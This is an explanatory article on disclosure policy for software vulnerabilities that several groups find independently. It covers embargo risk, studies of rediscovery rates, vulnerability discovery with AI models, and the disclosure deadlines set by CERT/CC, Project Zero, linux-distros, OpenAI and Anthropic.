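# Publication policies when several groups independently find the same vulnerability

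## What is a simultaneous discovery, and which rules does it upset?

In computer security, a simultaneous discovery happens when two or more parties independently find the same flaw before it is public. An invented example shows the trouble this causes. On a Monday in March, a university team finds a flaw in a free software library that thousands of programs use to open images. Anyone who sends a doctored picture can take over the computer that opens it. The team writes privately to the library's maintainers and promises to say nothing for 90 days while they repair it. The next Monday, a small security company independently finds the same flaw and also writes to the maintainers. The company wants to publish on Friday, even though the maintainers have no repair ready, because it thinks users should switch off image previews at once.

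### The terms

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that someone can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. Many vulnerabilities are programming errors, but CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and companies handle vulnerabilities, also lists configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes. An *exploit* is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers often write a simple one, called a "proof of concept", to show that a vulnerability is real. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

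The *finder* is the person, team or company that discovers the vulnerability and usually also reports it. The *vendor* is whoever can fix the product, usually called the *maintainer* in free software. A *coordinator* is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps them agree on a common date. A *CVE number* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) publicly identifies one particular vulnerability, so that a vendor, a journalist and a system administrator can be sure they are discussing the same one.

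### How coordinated disclosure works

Both finders in the invented case began by writing to the maintainers in private. This is the first step of *coordinated disclosure*, in which a finder reports a flaw privately and the details are published after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the sequence, which CERT/CC adapted from an international standard. After receiving the report, the vendor checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against the other reports in its queue. The vendor then writes and tests a patch, and the finder may check that it works. On the agreed day the parties publish an advisory, normally with the patch and a CVE number. The flaw remains on each machine until its owner installs the patch.

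Distributors often receive advance notice between the fix and publication. The image library in the example sits inside browsers, phones and operating systems that other companies ship, and customers cannot install a fix until those companies build it into their products. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes one such chain for Android phones. The library's developer repairs the code, Google adds the repair to Android, the phone maker updates its own version, and the network carrier tests the result before the customer receives it. If distributors hear of the flaw on the same day as everyone else, attackers can start work while most users still have nothing to install. For this reason, the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* has maintainers prepare a list of advance recipients, along with a private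 place to develop patches.

From the first report to the day of publication, everyone involved is under an *embargo*, an agreement to say nothing until a set date.

The rival practice is *full disclosure*, in which the finder publishes everything to everybody at once, typically with a proof of concept and, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes, sometimes without telling the vendor beforehand. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) gives two reasons for it: attackers may already be using the flaw, so users should be able to protect themselves immediately, and publicity pushes vendors to hurry. The case for coordination is that users are safer if the patch arrives before the details. A commenter on Google's post added that immediate warning helps only administrators who understand the problem and can change their settings straight away, since most home users never see a disclosure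 mailing list. Google wrote that there was no particular consensus on which practice was safer.

Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC and many others dropped the older term because vendors and finders used it against each other. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, and finders call it irresponsible to take so long to produce one.

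### Where the 90 days came from

The finders had a point, because a vendor that alone chooses the date can keep postponing it. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, recalled that Google's researchers had left the timing to vendors for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. In 2010 Google proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for critical flaws in widely deployed software. Project Zero, which started in 2014, set a 90-day deadline instead, and Google extended it to the rest of the company in February 2015.

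Google (2015) chose 90 days by comparison with other deadlines, which were 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerability reports. It called its choice "middle-of-the-road". It also reported that vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 85% of the 154 Project Zero flaws they had fixed by then, and for 95% of the 73 that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since October 2014. The 95% figure slightly overstates the policy's success, because October was only four and a half months earlier and a flaw that needed six months to fix could not yet have been counted.

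Vendors objected to the deadline. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that in January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft software before Microsoft had patched it, for the second time, and within two weeks did the same to Apple. In February, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. Ninety days has since become a widespread convention, though according to PortSwigger, FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, recommends embargoes without a set length.

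Google defended its deadlines partly by pointing to rediscovery. In 2010 it wrote that attackers often find the same flaws while vendors delay, and in 2015 that a flaw in a prominent product is "often already known by advanced and stealthy actors". It gave no figures for either claim. Even so, a 90-day deadline already allows to some extent for the general chance that somebody else has the flaw. In the invented case, the company's letter shows that somebody else does have this particular flaw.

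### Four ways to arrive at the same report

On the second Monday, the maintainers have what looks like a *duplicate report*, a report of a flaw that someone else has already reported to them. What they can infer from it about the danger depends on how the company learned of the flaw.

The company may have found the flaw by itself. CERT/CC speaks of independent discovery when two or more parties find the same vulnerability without knowing of each other's work. The definition applies whether they find it a week or two months apart. The discovery counts as simultaneous as long as the flaw is still unpublished when the later party finds it.

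Somebody at the company may also have picked up a hint. CERT/CC lists some ordinary leaks: an email copied to the wrong person, a researcher who talks too much at a conference, a tweet that names only a product. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* warns that even a casual remark about interesting finds in a product can prompt someone else to look there. Google Project Zero now releases a hint of about this size on purpose. Under the trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of each report. Project Zero argues that this does not materially help attackers, because all sufficiently complex software contains vulnerabilities. That argument is convincing for something as large as a phone's operating system, but less so for a small image library, where the announcement could narrow the search to a few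 files. A patch that appears in a public code repository before the official release reveals much more. Project Zero considers this usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, since attackers read such changes to learn what they fix.

A third possibility is that the company has found a *variant*, a flaw closely related to the university's. It could be the same mistake in another part of the library, or a way around the first patch. The same mistake can also turn up in unrelated products, because programmers copy faulty examples from books and tutorials. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps with a similar weakness in their encrypted connections, and its spot checks showed that in many of them, part of the cause was that different developers had made the same mistakes. A practical test is whether the patch for one report also fixes the other. If it doesn't, the maintainers have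 a second repair to make, however similar the reports are. A policy can still link the two reports. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* describes rules for 2020 under which details of an incomplete fix were added to the original report and received no new deadline.

Finally, the second report may be a copy of the first. The same report sometimes reaches the vendor by two routes, such as directly and through a coordinator. Finders also sometimes copy reports deliberately. Many vendors run *bug bounties*, which pay for reports, and CERT/CC has seen finders pass their reports to others before submitting them, so that several people can report the same flaw and perhaps share a larger payout.

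These histories call for different responses. An independent discovery suggests that the flaw is easy to find, so others may have found it and kept quiet. A leak is not evidence that the flaw is easy to find, but the secret has already escaped once, so the maintainers may still want to publish early, and they will want to learn who else heard. A variant means more repair work and perhaps a new date for everything, because publishing the first flaw may lead readers to the second. The maintainers learn nothing about attackers from a copy of the first report. If they rushed out a half-tested patch because of one, they would give up the embargo for no reason. A rule that ended every embargo at the second report would also let anyone end one by asking a friend to resend the first.

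People handling a vulnerability can find it hard to tell an independent discovery from a leak. In 2014 the security company Codenomicon and Google independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak, and the flaw quickly became public. CERT/CC considers this a failure of coordination, since a calmer response might have had more fixes in place by the day of disclosure. The team was wrong about the leak, but its urgency is easier to defend, because two independent finds within a short time are also a reason to hurry. In the confusion, Heartbleed also received two CVE numbers, one of which the issuers later withdrew.

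Two finds may be less of a coincidence than they look, even when the finders had no contact, because researchers follow trends in what they examine and use many of the same tools. CERT/CC therefore advises anyone judging whether finds were independent to consider how much attention the product was getting at the time. Estimates of how often separate finders discover the same vulnerability range from about 2% to 22%, depending on the product and the counting method.

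### What the second finder does to the embargo

An embargo works as long as few people know of the flaw and all of them have agreed to stay silent. According to Google Project Zero, if only the vendor and the reporter know, the vendor can fix the flaw without urgency.

Each added party who knows about a vulnerability makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* gives an example in which every party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case. The chance that none of *n* parties leaks is then 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 99% for 10 parties, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in Log4j, a component of many Java programs. At the same leak rate, the chance that none of that many parties leaks is about one in five.

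That calculation covers only people who were told about the flaw, and nobody told the security company in the hypothetical case. If *r* is the chance that an outsider finds the flaw and publishes it before the embargo ends, and if this happens independently of leaks, the chance that the secret lasts falls to 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> × (1 − *r*). More careful insiders raise only the first factor. A shorter embargo raises both but leaves less time for the patch.

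The company has also made no promises. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an embargo as a courtesy to the vendor unless a binding agreement exists, and says CERT/CC knows of no requirement that finders report to vendors at all. So the maintainers can ask the company to wait, but they cannot insist unless it has signed something, such as the terms of a bounty programme. Asking is awkward because the natural explanation is that another team found the vulnerability first and has a publication date, information the university team may have expected the maintainers to keep private. If the company publishes on Friday anyway, CERT/CC advises ending the embargo immediately and giving users whatever guidance is available.

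A criminal group or an intelligence service that found the same flaw would have no reason to tell the maintainers, so the two reports they have received give only a minimum count of the people who know about it. CERT/CC considers it reasonable to conclude from a truly independent second report that adversaries may also know about the flaw, and it advises vendors to consider speeding up. However, it does not make early publication automatic, preferring to decide case by case. That caution seems right, because a second report makes it more likely that some attacker knows about the flaw, but by an unknown amount, whereas publishing without a patch reveals it to every attacker who looks.

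The maintainers and the two finders face three questions. The first is whether to publish at the end of the university's 90 days, on the company's Friday, or on a date in between. The second is who gets credit. The university team found the flaw a week before the company did, which gives it *priority*, the claim to have found the flaw first. But if the company publishes on Friday, the public will hear of the flaw from the company, and the maintainers must decide whose name goes in the advisory and who receives any reward.

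The remaining question is what to publish, and there are options between silence and full disclosure. Under *limited disclosure*, a finder releases enough for users to protect themselves but withholds the proof of concept and other technical details, in the hope of slowing attackers until a patch is out. On Friday, the company could tell people to switch off image previews and publish nothing more. How long this would delay attackers depends on how much the warning helps them find the flaw.

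## How often do separate finders hit the same flaw, and why?

The maintainers of the image library know that two teams have found their flaw, but more often maintainers have a single report and must guess whether anyone else has found the flaw too. The *rediscovery rate*, the share of known but unpublished flaws that someone else finds within a stated period, would help them estimate this. Researchers who measured it before the spread of AI tools found rates from under 1% to about 20% over three months. Much of that gap comes from differences in whose flaws they counted and whom they accepted as a second finder.

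### Duplicates in public records

Researchers can't count discoveries that nobody reports, so they use reports as a proxy for discoveries. In 2005 Andy Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited more than one party. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) gives his result as 14 flaws, or 7.69% of those in the bulletins, which implies a total of about 182. Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla, who had argued that finding and patching flaws does little good in the long run. If nobody else would ever find a flaw, patching it protects no one, and the patch may show attackers where to look. A rate near 8% is evidence against that argument, but 14 cases is a small sample, and parties credited for the same flaw sometimes worked together.

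Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, built a much larger collection of 2,679 records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They included flaws that the projects rated high or critical, and also medium ones for OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it before it became public, and counted it only once no matter how many duplicates it had. By this measure, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is based on 2 flaws out of 57, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 12%.

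In a typical case from the Chrome records, a community member who goes by SkyLined reported a flaw on February 3, 2011, and David Westin of Microsoft reported the same one on February 14.

These percentages come from the revised edition of October 2017. The rates in the first edition, from July, were about three points higher for both browsers. For Chrome, Herr and his co-authors had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the project's tracker, but some of those labels marked repeat reports by one person or by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. For the revision, they checked the labelled reports by hand and kept only those from different parties.

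Atefi and colleagues studied the same two browsers with more data and included flaws of every severity. They collected 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. In stable releases, the versions ordinary people run, 8.63% of the Chromium flaws and 9.27% of the Firefox flaws had a second finder. In development releases, which mostly testers use, the shares were 4.26% for Chromium and 12.37% for Firefox.

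Fewer reporters and faster patching help explain the low figure for Chromium's development releases. Only 198 outside reporters worked on them, against 1,297 for the stable releases, and Google patched their flaws after 12 days on average, against 81, which left little time for a second person to find the same flaw. Taking both differences into account, Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in development releases, and that testers remove many of the easy ones before the software reaches the public.

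### A private stock of flaws

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a very different collection in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They obtained data on 207 zero-days (flaws that attackers can use before the vendor learns of them) from a private research group whose stock spanned 14 years. According to Herr and colleagues, the study found that outsiders publicly disclosed an average of 5.76% of these flaws within a year, and fewer than 1% within 90 days.

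Ablon and Bogart believed that the stock of 207 flaws was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold, but they warned against applying their rate to other kinds of flaw. Herr and colleagues objected that only 61% of the flaws had accurate dates, which leaves about 127, or nine a year. The data also remain secret, so nobody else can check the count.

| Study | Flaws counted | What made a rediscovery | Result |
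|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | About 182 in Microsoft bulletins | Microsoft credited more than one party | 7.69% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679, mostly high or critical, in four products | Two parties reported the flaw before it was public | 12.7% overall, 3.5% to 21.9% by product |
| Ablon and Bogart, 2017 | 207 in a private stock | The flaw came to light publicly | 5.76% in a year, under 1% in 90 days |
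| Atefi and colleagues | 21,453 in Chromium, 4,804 in Firefox | A second person reported the flaw | 8.63% and 9.27% in stable releases |

### Why the figures disagree

Someone who stockpiles secret flaws for use has good reason to prefer those that others will miss, whereas a public tracker takes in whatever people find. Some evidence suggests that less serious flaws attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, told Herr and colleagues that finders duplicated 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers. In the Chromium browser, however, critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate, which Atefi and colleagues attribute partly to the larger rewards for finding them. Low-severity flaws still had a higher rate than moderate and high-severity ones.

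The studies also differ on who counts as a second finder. Those based on public records count any two reporters, including an outsider and a member of the vendor's staff. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only when a flaw from a secret stock became public knowledge. Both methods miss finders who keep quiet, such as a second government.

The number of duplicate reports also depends on the length of the window between the first report and the patch. Duplicates stop almost completely once a patch is out, because there is little left to gain from sending one. A project that patches quickly will therefore record few duplicates even if its flaws are easy to find. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that the window in open-source projects could be as short as seven days.

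Record-keeping errors also affect the counts. A vendor may close a second report as already known without linking it to the first, or may never record that its own staff had found the flaw earlier. OpenSSL's records credit only Neel Mehta of Google with Heartbleed, so the OpenSSL figure above omits the best-known double discovery. Other errors inflate the count, because bounty hunters occasionally file one flaw under several names. Herr and colleagues expect that, on balance, they undercounted double discoveries.

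A maintainer who has just received a report should give more weight to the public figures, because those studies counted how often a second party found the same flaw before it was patched. An intelligence agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret is in a situation closer to the one RAND studied. The choice of rate makes a practical difference. Android had 287 recorded high and critical flaws in 2016, and Herr and colleagues calculate that a 6% rate would mean second finders for at least 17 of them, while 21.9% would mean 63.

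### From a yearly rate to a 90-day risk

RAND's main figure covers a year, while a standard embargo lasts 90 days. The simplest conversion assumes that a second discovery is equally likely on every day of the year. If λ is the rate of rediscovery per year and *T* is the length of the embargo in years, the chance of at least one rediscovery is

P = 1 − exp(−λ*T*).

Studies usually report the share *p* of flaws that someone rediscovers within a year. Setting *T* to 1 gives λ = −ln(1 − *p*). For a share of 5.7%, close to RAND's, λ is 0.059 and the risk over the 90-day embargo (0.247 of a year) is about 1.4%. For a share of 20%, λ is 0.223 and the risk is about 5.4%.

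The browser and phone data do not fit this formula. In Herr and colleagues' Chrome records, second finders had reported 6.9% of the flaws after one month, 9.5% after three months and 10.2% after a year. Starting from 10.2% a year, the formula predicts only 2.6% after three months. For Android, it predicts 5.9% after three months, but the measured figure was 20.2%. RAND's measured rate is instead lower than the formula predicts, at under 1% in 90 days compared with 1.4%.

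Patching explains part of the early rush of duplicates in the public data, because a tracker stops collecting them when the patch appears. The rest arises because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that 10 of every 100 flaws are easy, with a 60% chance each month of being found by a second group, and that the other 90 are hard, with a 1% chance each year. About 6 of the 100 will have a second finder after one month, just under 10 after three months, and about 11 after a year. These invented numbers are close to the Chrome record, even though the easy flaws and the hard flaws each follow the formula when taken separately.

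Atefi and colleagues tested whether patching alone could explain why rediscovery becomes less likely over time. For each day after a flaw's first report, they calculated the share of still-unpatched flaws that someone rediscovered that day. This share still fell over time, with a long tail after the early peak. They infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while the rest can stay hidden for a long time. They could not fully explain the early peak in stable releases. Neither browser's reward rules supported the idea that bug hunters hold flaws back until a stable release because it pays more.

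For popular software, the measured three-month rate is a better guide than a converted yearly one. Under the formula, cutting an embargo from three months to one removes about two thirds of the risk of a second finder, but in the Chrome data it would remove only about a quarter, because most second finders arrive in the first month.

### The evidence from 2026

All of these records end by 2022, before language models could search large bodies of code for flaws. Nobody has yet repeated the studies with newer data, and the evidence from 2026 is much weaker.

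In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Douglas Bagnall wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba were being reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026). Bagnall works on Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. An earlier message in the discussion described duplicates from independent groups using language models, which arrived while an embargo was still running. Linux kernel developers have also seen duplicates arrive on the same day. Bagnall's figure, like the 12.7% in the Belfer study, is a share of flaws, and it is more than twice as high. But it is his impression of one project, and he did not give a count or a period, or say how many of the reporters had used AI tools.

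According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Cloudflare security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in April that let anyone complete purchases in an online shop for zero dollars. The vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand also quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of nearly identical ones within days of an AI-assisted find.

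One case can't establish a rate. Anand told the story because it was striking, and nobody knows how many of his other reports were the first of their kind. Trying to buy something without paying is also an obvious test of a shop. Some of the eleven reports in his case may not have been independent, because bounties give finders a reason to share reports. Collisions this large happened before AI tools too, since one flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had 11 duplicates, one report more than in Anand's case.

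A test by Echo, a software security firm, seems to show the opposite. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reported in November that Echo had used its own search framework to run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same three open-source packages. The models flagged 121 distinct potential issues. All three flagged one of these, two models flagged another 20, and each of the remaining 100 came from only one model. On one package, GPT-5.6 Sol found six of the seven issues that passed Echo's validation. On another, GLM-5.3 had six validated findings that the other two models missed.

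Echo sells a related product. The design of its study may understate the overlap between models, because many of the 121 issues could be false alarms. The nine runs produced 446 raw findings, which Echo cut to 152. It then ran automated proof-of-concept tests on 55 of the serious ones. Forty-two passed, but some of those may be the same flaw counted for more than one model, and Echo did not test findings the models rated medium or low. Bagnall noticed that each of Samba's invalid reports seemed to be invalid in a different way. If that holds for AI findings in general, false alarms will rarely coincide, and a list with many of them will show little overlap even if the models agree on most of the real flaws.

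Echo also ran each model only once per package, so it could not separate differences between its three models from variation between runs of the same model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed flaws, and the more useful lesson was how much the results varied. Echo described its exercise as a controlled comparison and did not claim it was a comprehensive benchmark.

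Even so, the general finding has some support. *Beyond Fable*, by the security company SRLabs, compared a different set of models and reports that together they found far more than any one did.

### How a crowd can collide when the models disagree

Bagnall and Anand describe crowds of people searching the same product, whereas Echo compared three single searches. Suppose any one search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. Comparing a few searches will show little overlap. But once one person has found the flaw, the chance that at least one of 20 others also finds it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. With 50 others it is 92%. A vendor with a popular product gets reports from the whole crowd, so it sees many duplicates even if any two searchers rarely find the same flaw.

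Two or more models flagged 21 of Echo's 121 issues (17%). That rate falls between the older rates for Chrome and Android, so it is less unusual than the headline suggests. The comparison is rough because Echo's issues are unconfirmed.

The crowd's searches are not independent either, since many people use the same model. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security firm Vidoc found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in three runs out of three, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Two people who used Opus on that code would probably both find the flaw, while someone using GPT-5.4 would probably miss it. Defenders who check their code with a single model therefore get little assurance about what an attacker will find with another. And if a popular model finds a flaw reliably, defenders should expect that many other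 people can find it too.

### Four causes of collision

Shared tools led to duplicates long before language models. A *fuzzer*, for instance, feeds junk data to a program until it crashes, and two people who run similar fuzzers on the same browser will often hit the same crash. Herr and colleagues counted such cases as real rediscoveries because malicious groups can run widely available tools too. Another contributor to the oss-security discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) applied the same logic to embargoes, reasoning that if the next person to run the tool is honest, the project receives a duplicate report, and if not, attackers have a working exploit while the project is still keeping the flaw secret. However, SRLabs found that changing the prompts led the same model to materially different flaws.

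Researchers tend to examine the same software when it is in fashion. In 2015 the security company Zimperium disclosed a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files, one of which let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. Researchers then found related flaws there, and Herr and colleagues record that several of these had more than one finder. Their Android data cover July 2015 to November 2016, almost exactly the period of greatest interest in Stagefright. That may partly explain why Android's rate is the highest of the four.

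A new paper or advisory can draw attention to a product, and it may also tell readers what kind of mistake to look for. Experiments with AI models give some idea of how much such a hint helps. The code-scanning company Semgrep tested five models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints, and giving the models a whole file containing a flaw was not enough. AISLE, which builds a competing AI system for finding flaws, showed models only the relevant code. In its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models then detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a small one that cost $0.11 per million tokens of text. The results are compatible because the two companies tested different things. Finding the right place in the code is the hard part, at which most people fail,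 and anything that reveals the place lets nearly everyone find the flaw.

The last cause is that finders pick up the easy flaws first. About 20% of the Chrome flaws with one duplicate went on to receive more, as did about 30% of those in Firefox and Android, compared with overall rates of 10.8% to 21.9%. A flaw that has a second finder is therefore more likely to get a third than an ordinary flaw is to get a second, as one would expect if some flaws are easier to find. Ordinary software bugs show the same pattern in a more extreme form. *Rediscovery Datasets* (Sadat, Bener and Miranskyy, 2017) gathered about 914,000 bug reports from three groups of open-source projects. In one of these groups, KDE, 70% of the reports concerned bugs that nobody reported again, while users reported one bug another 405 times.

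These causes also affect how long a collision remains likely. If researchers collide because they are all working on a fashionable topic, the risk falls when they move on to something else. An easy flaw stays easy to find until someone patches it, and a new model can suddenly make a hard flaw easy to find for everyone with access to the model.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap between finders can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has reported yet. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later estimates the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

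Suppose that one team finds 40 flaws in a program, a second team independently finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 40, or a quarter. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 flaws are a quarter of all the flaws in the program, so there are about 200:

40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

Together the teams know of 80 different flaws, which leaves about 120 undiscovered.

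The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When they are not, the estimate comes out too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and the larger overlap makes their searches look more thorough than they were. Suppose the program really has 400 flaws, 40 easy and 360 hard. The first team finds 16 easy ones and 24 hard ones. The second finds 20 easy ones and 30 hard ones. If the teams work independently, their expected overlap is 8 easy flaws (40% of 50% of 40) and 2 hard ones (1/15 of 1/12 of 360). The lists again contain 40 and 50 flaws with 10 in common, and the formula again gives 200, half the true number.

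In general, let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the chances that the first and second team find a given flaw. If *N* is the true number of flaws, the estimate will be roughly

*N* / (1 + *C*),

where *C* is the covariance of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> across all flaws, divided by the product of their averages. It is positive when the flaws that are easy for one team tend to be easy for the other. In the example it equals 1, which is why the estimate is half the truth.

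The same example shows why public and secret collections can have such different rediscovery rates. The second team found half of the first team's easy flaws but only 2 of its 24 hard ones. If the first team had kept only its hard flaws, its collection would have a rediscovery rate of about 8%, even though the second team searched the same program with the same skill.

The estimate can also be too high, because *C* is negative when two teams specialise in different kinds of flaw. Atefi and colleagues found signs of such specialisation at Chromium, where internal reports most often concerned programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, and outside reports most often concerned programs using memory they had already released. Different AI models may also specialise in this way. False alarms raise the estimate further, because they lengthen each team's list and almost never appear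 on both.

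## When should a flaw be published once a second finder appears?

In the invented case, the university team and the security company do not know about each other. Both wrote to the maintainers in private, so only the maintainers can see that the two reports describe the same flaw. The maintainers have to decide how much to tell each side before anyone can agree on a publication date.

### How finders learn of each other

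Two reports in the same inbox are fairly easy to match. CERT/CC advises the vendor to check that the second report is independent, and not the first one arriving by another route. Without giving anything away, the maintainers can ask the company which version it tested and what made it look at that code, and request the picture that triggers the flaw. If the university's draft patch makes that picture harmless, both finders probably found the same flaw.

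Matching reports is harder when they go to different places. The company might have written to a phone maker, a Linux distributor or a national response team, in which case nobody has both. There may also be no coordinator to compare them, since FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* define that role as optional.

Confidentiality rules also keep one finder's report from reaching another. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre gives the vendor a finder's name unless the finder objects, but it updates finders only as far as it can without revealing what others told it in confidence. Distributors of Linux and similar systems receive advance notice through private mailing lists known as linux-distros. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may not share a report,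 or hint at it, beyond the colleagues who need it, unless the reporter agrees. Project Zero (2019) asks vendors not to pass its reports to third parties unnecessarily, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

A few public records can help a finder judge whether someone else has reported the same flaw. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* is the running list that came out of the trial Willis announced. On November 3, 2026, it showed ten open reports about Apple's image codecs (the code that reads picture formats), all filed on August 25. Anyone who found a flaw in that code in September could see that a collision was possible, but would still have had to ask Apple whether their flaw was one of the ten.

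Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its Claude models find. Until a flaw's disclosure window closes, the ledger shows a *hash* in place of the details, which is a fingerprint computed from a text that can't be used to recover it. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that its description existed by a certain date. Hashes can't show that two teams found the same flaw, because changing a single word of a description changes the whole fingerprint, and two teams will never describe a flaw in exactly the same words.

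That leaves the maintainers as go-betweens. They can tell the university that someone else has reported the flaw and that the date may have to move. They can tell the company that its report is valid, that they were already working on a fix, and when they hope to release it. Neither message names anyone, though the company will guess that it was not first. The maintainers should keep each team's report, proof of concept and identity private until that team agrees to share them. They can also offer to introduce the teams, and carry messages between them if either declines.

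The company's plan to publish on Friday is more awkward, because the university needs to know about it but the company may have mentioned it in confidence. The simplest solution is for the maintainers to tell the company that they intend to warn the others involved that publication may be near, without naming the company. The company has little reason to object, since it is about to publish anyway.

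### Four possible responses

The maintainers could keep the university's 90-day date, or shorten the embargo and publish as soon as they have a patch. They could publish a *mitigation* first, a way for users to protect themselves without a patch, such as switching off image previews. Or they could publish everything immediately.

CERT/CC lets the participants in each case decide when to publish. It wants vendors to consider speeding up, but notes that a rediscovery is usually not a serious problem if the finders are cooperating with the vendor.

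The weakness of deciding case by case is that the vendor knows the most and often has the most to gain from waiting. A vendor that never mentions the duplicate report keeps control of the publication date, because a finder who doesn't know about the duplicate can't use it to argue for an earlier date. CERT/CC's advice therefore works only if the vendor tells each finder that the other exists. Vendors could promise in advance to do this within a few days of confirming a match, without promising a publication date.

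### What current policies provide

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier or later if attackers are using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline would not realistically help.

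Project Zero has changed its rules twice since the middle of 2025. Under the *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. The 2025 trial kept this schedule and added an early public notice of each report. On November 13, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a new policy without the extra 30 days. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the deadline is now a flat 90 days and will drop to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

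Openwall limits embargoes on its linux-distros lists to 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. It reports that the 44 embargoes that began between January and July 2025 had a median length of about seven days, although one lasted 20. These figures are not comparable with a 90-day deadline because they mostly cover the last stage of the disclosure process. Openwall asks reporters to consider contacting the software's developers first so that a fix is ready for the distributors, and it requires reporters of Linux kernel flaws to wait for the fix before contacting the lists.

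Two AI companies publish rules for the flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without consent, for example if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies the new deadlines to flaws the company reports from January 1, 2027, and lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days.

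PortSwigger reported that FIRST recommends embargoes without a set length. CERT/CC lists minimising exposure and responding quickly to early disclosure among the main principles of FIRST's guidelines.

| Publisher | Deadline | Rule for a second finder |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | None in the policy; its separate guidance is to decide case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | None for a private report; it may publish its own details once others have published theirs |
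| linux-distros | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | None for a private report; members may speak once others have published substantially everything |
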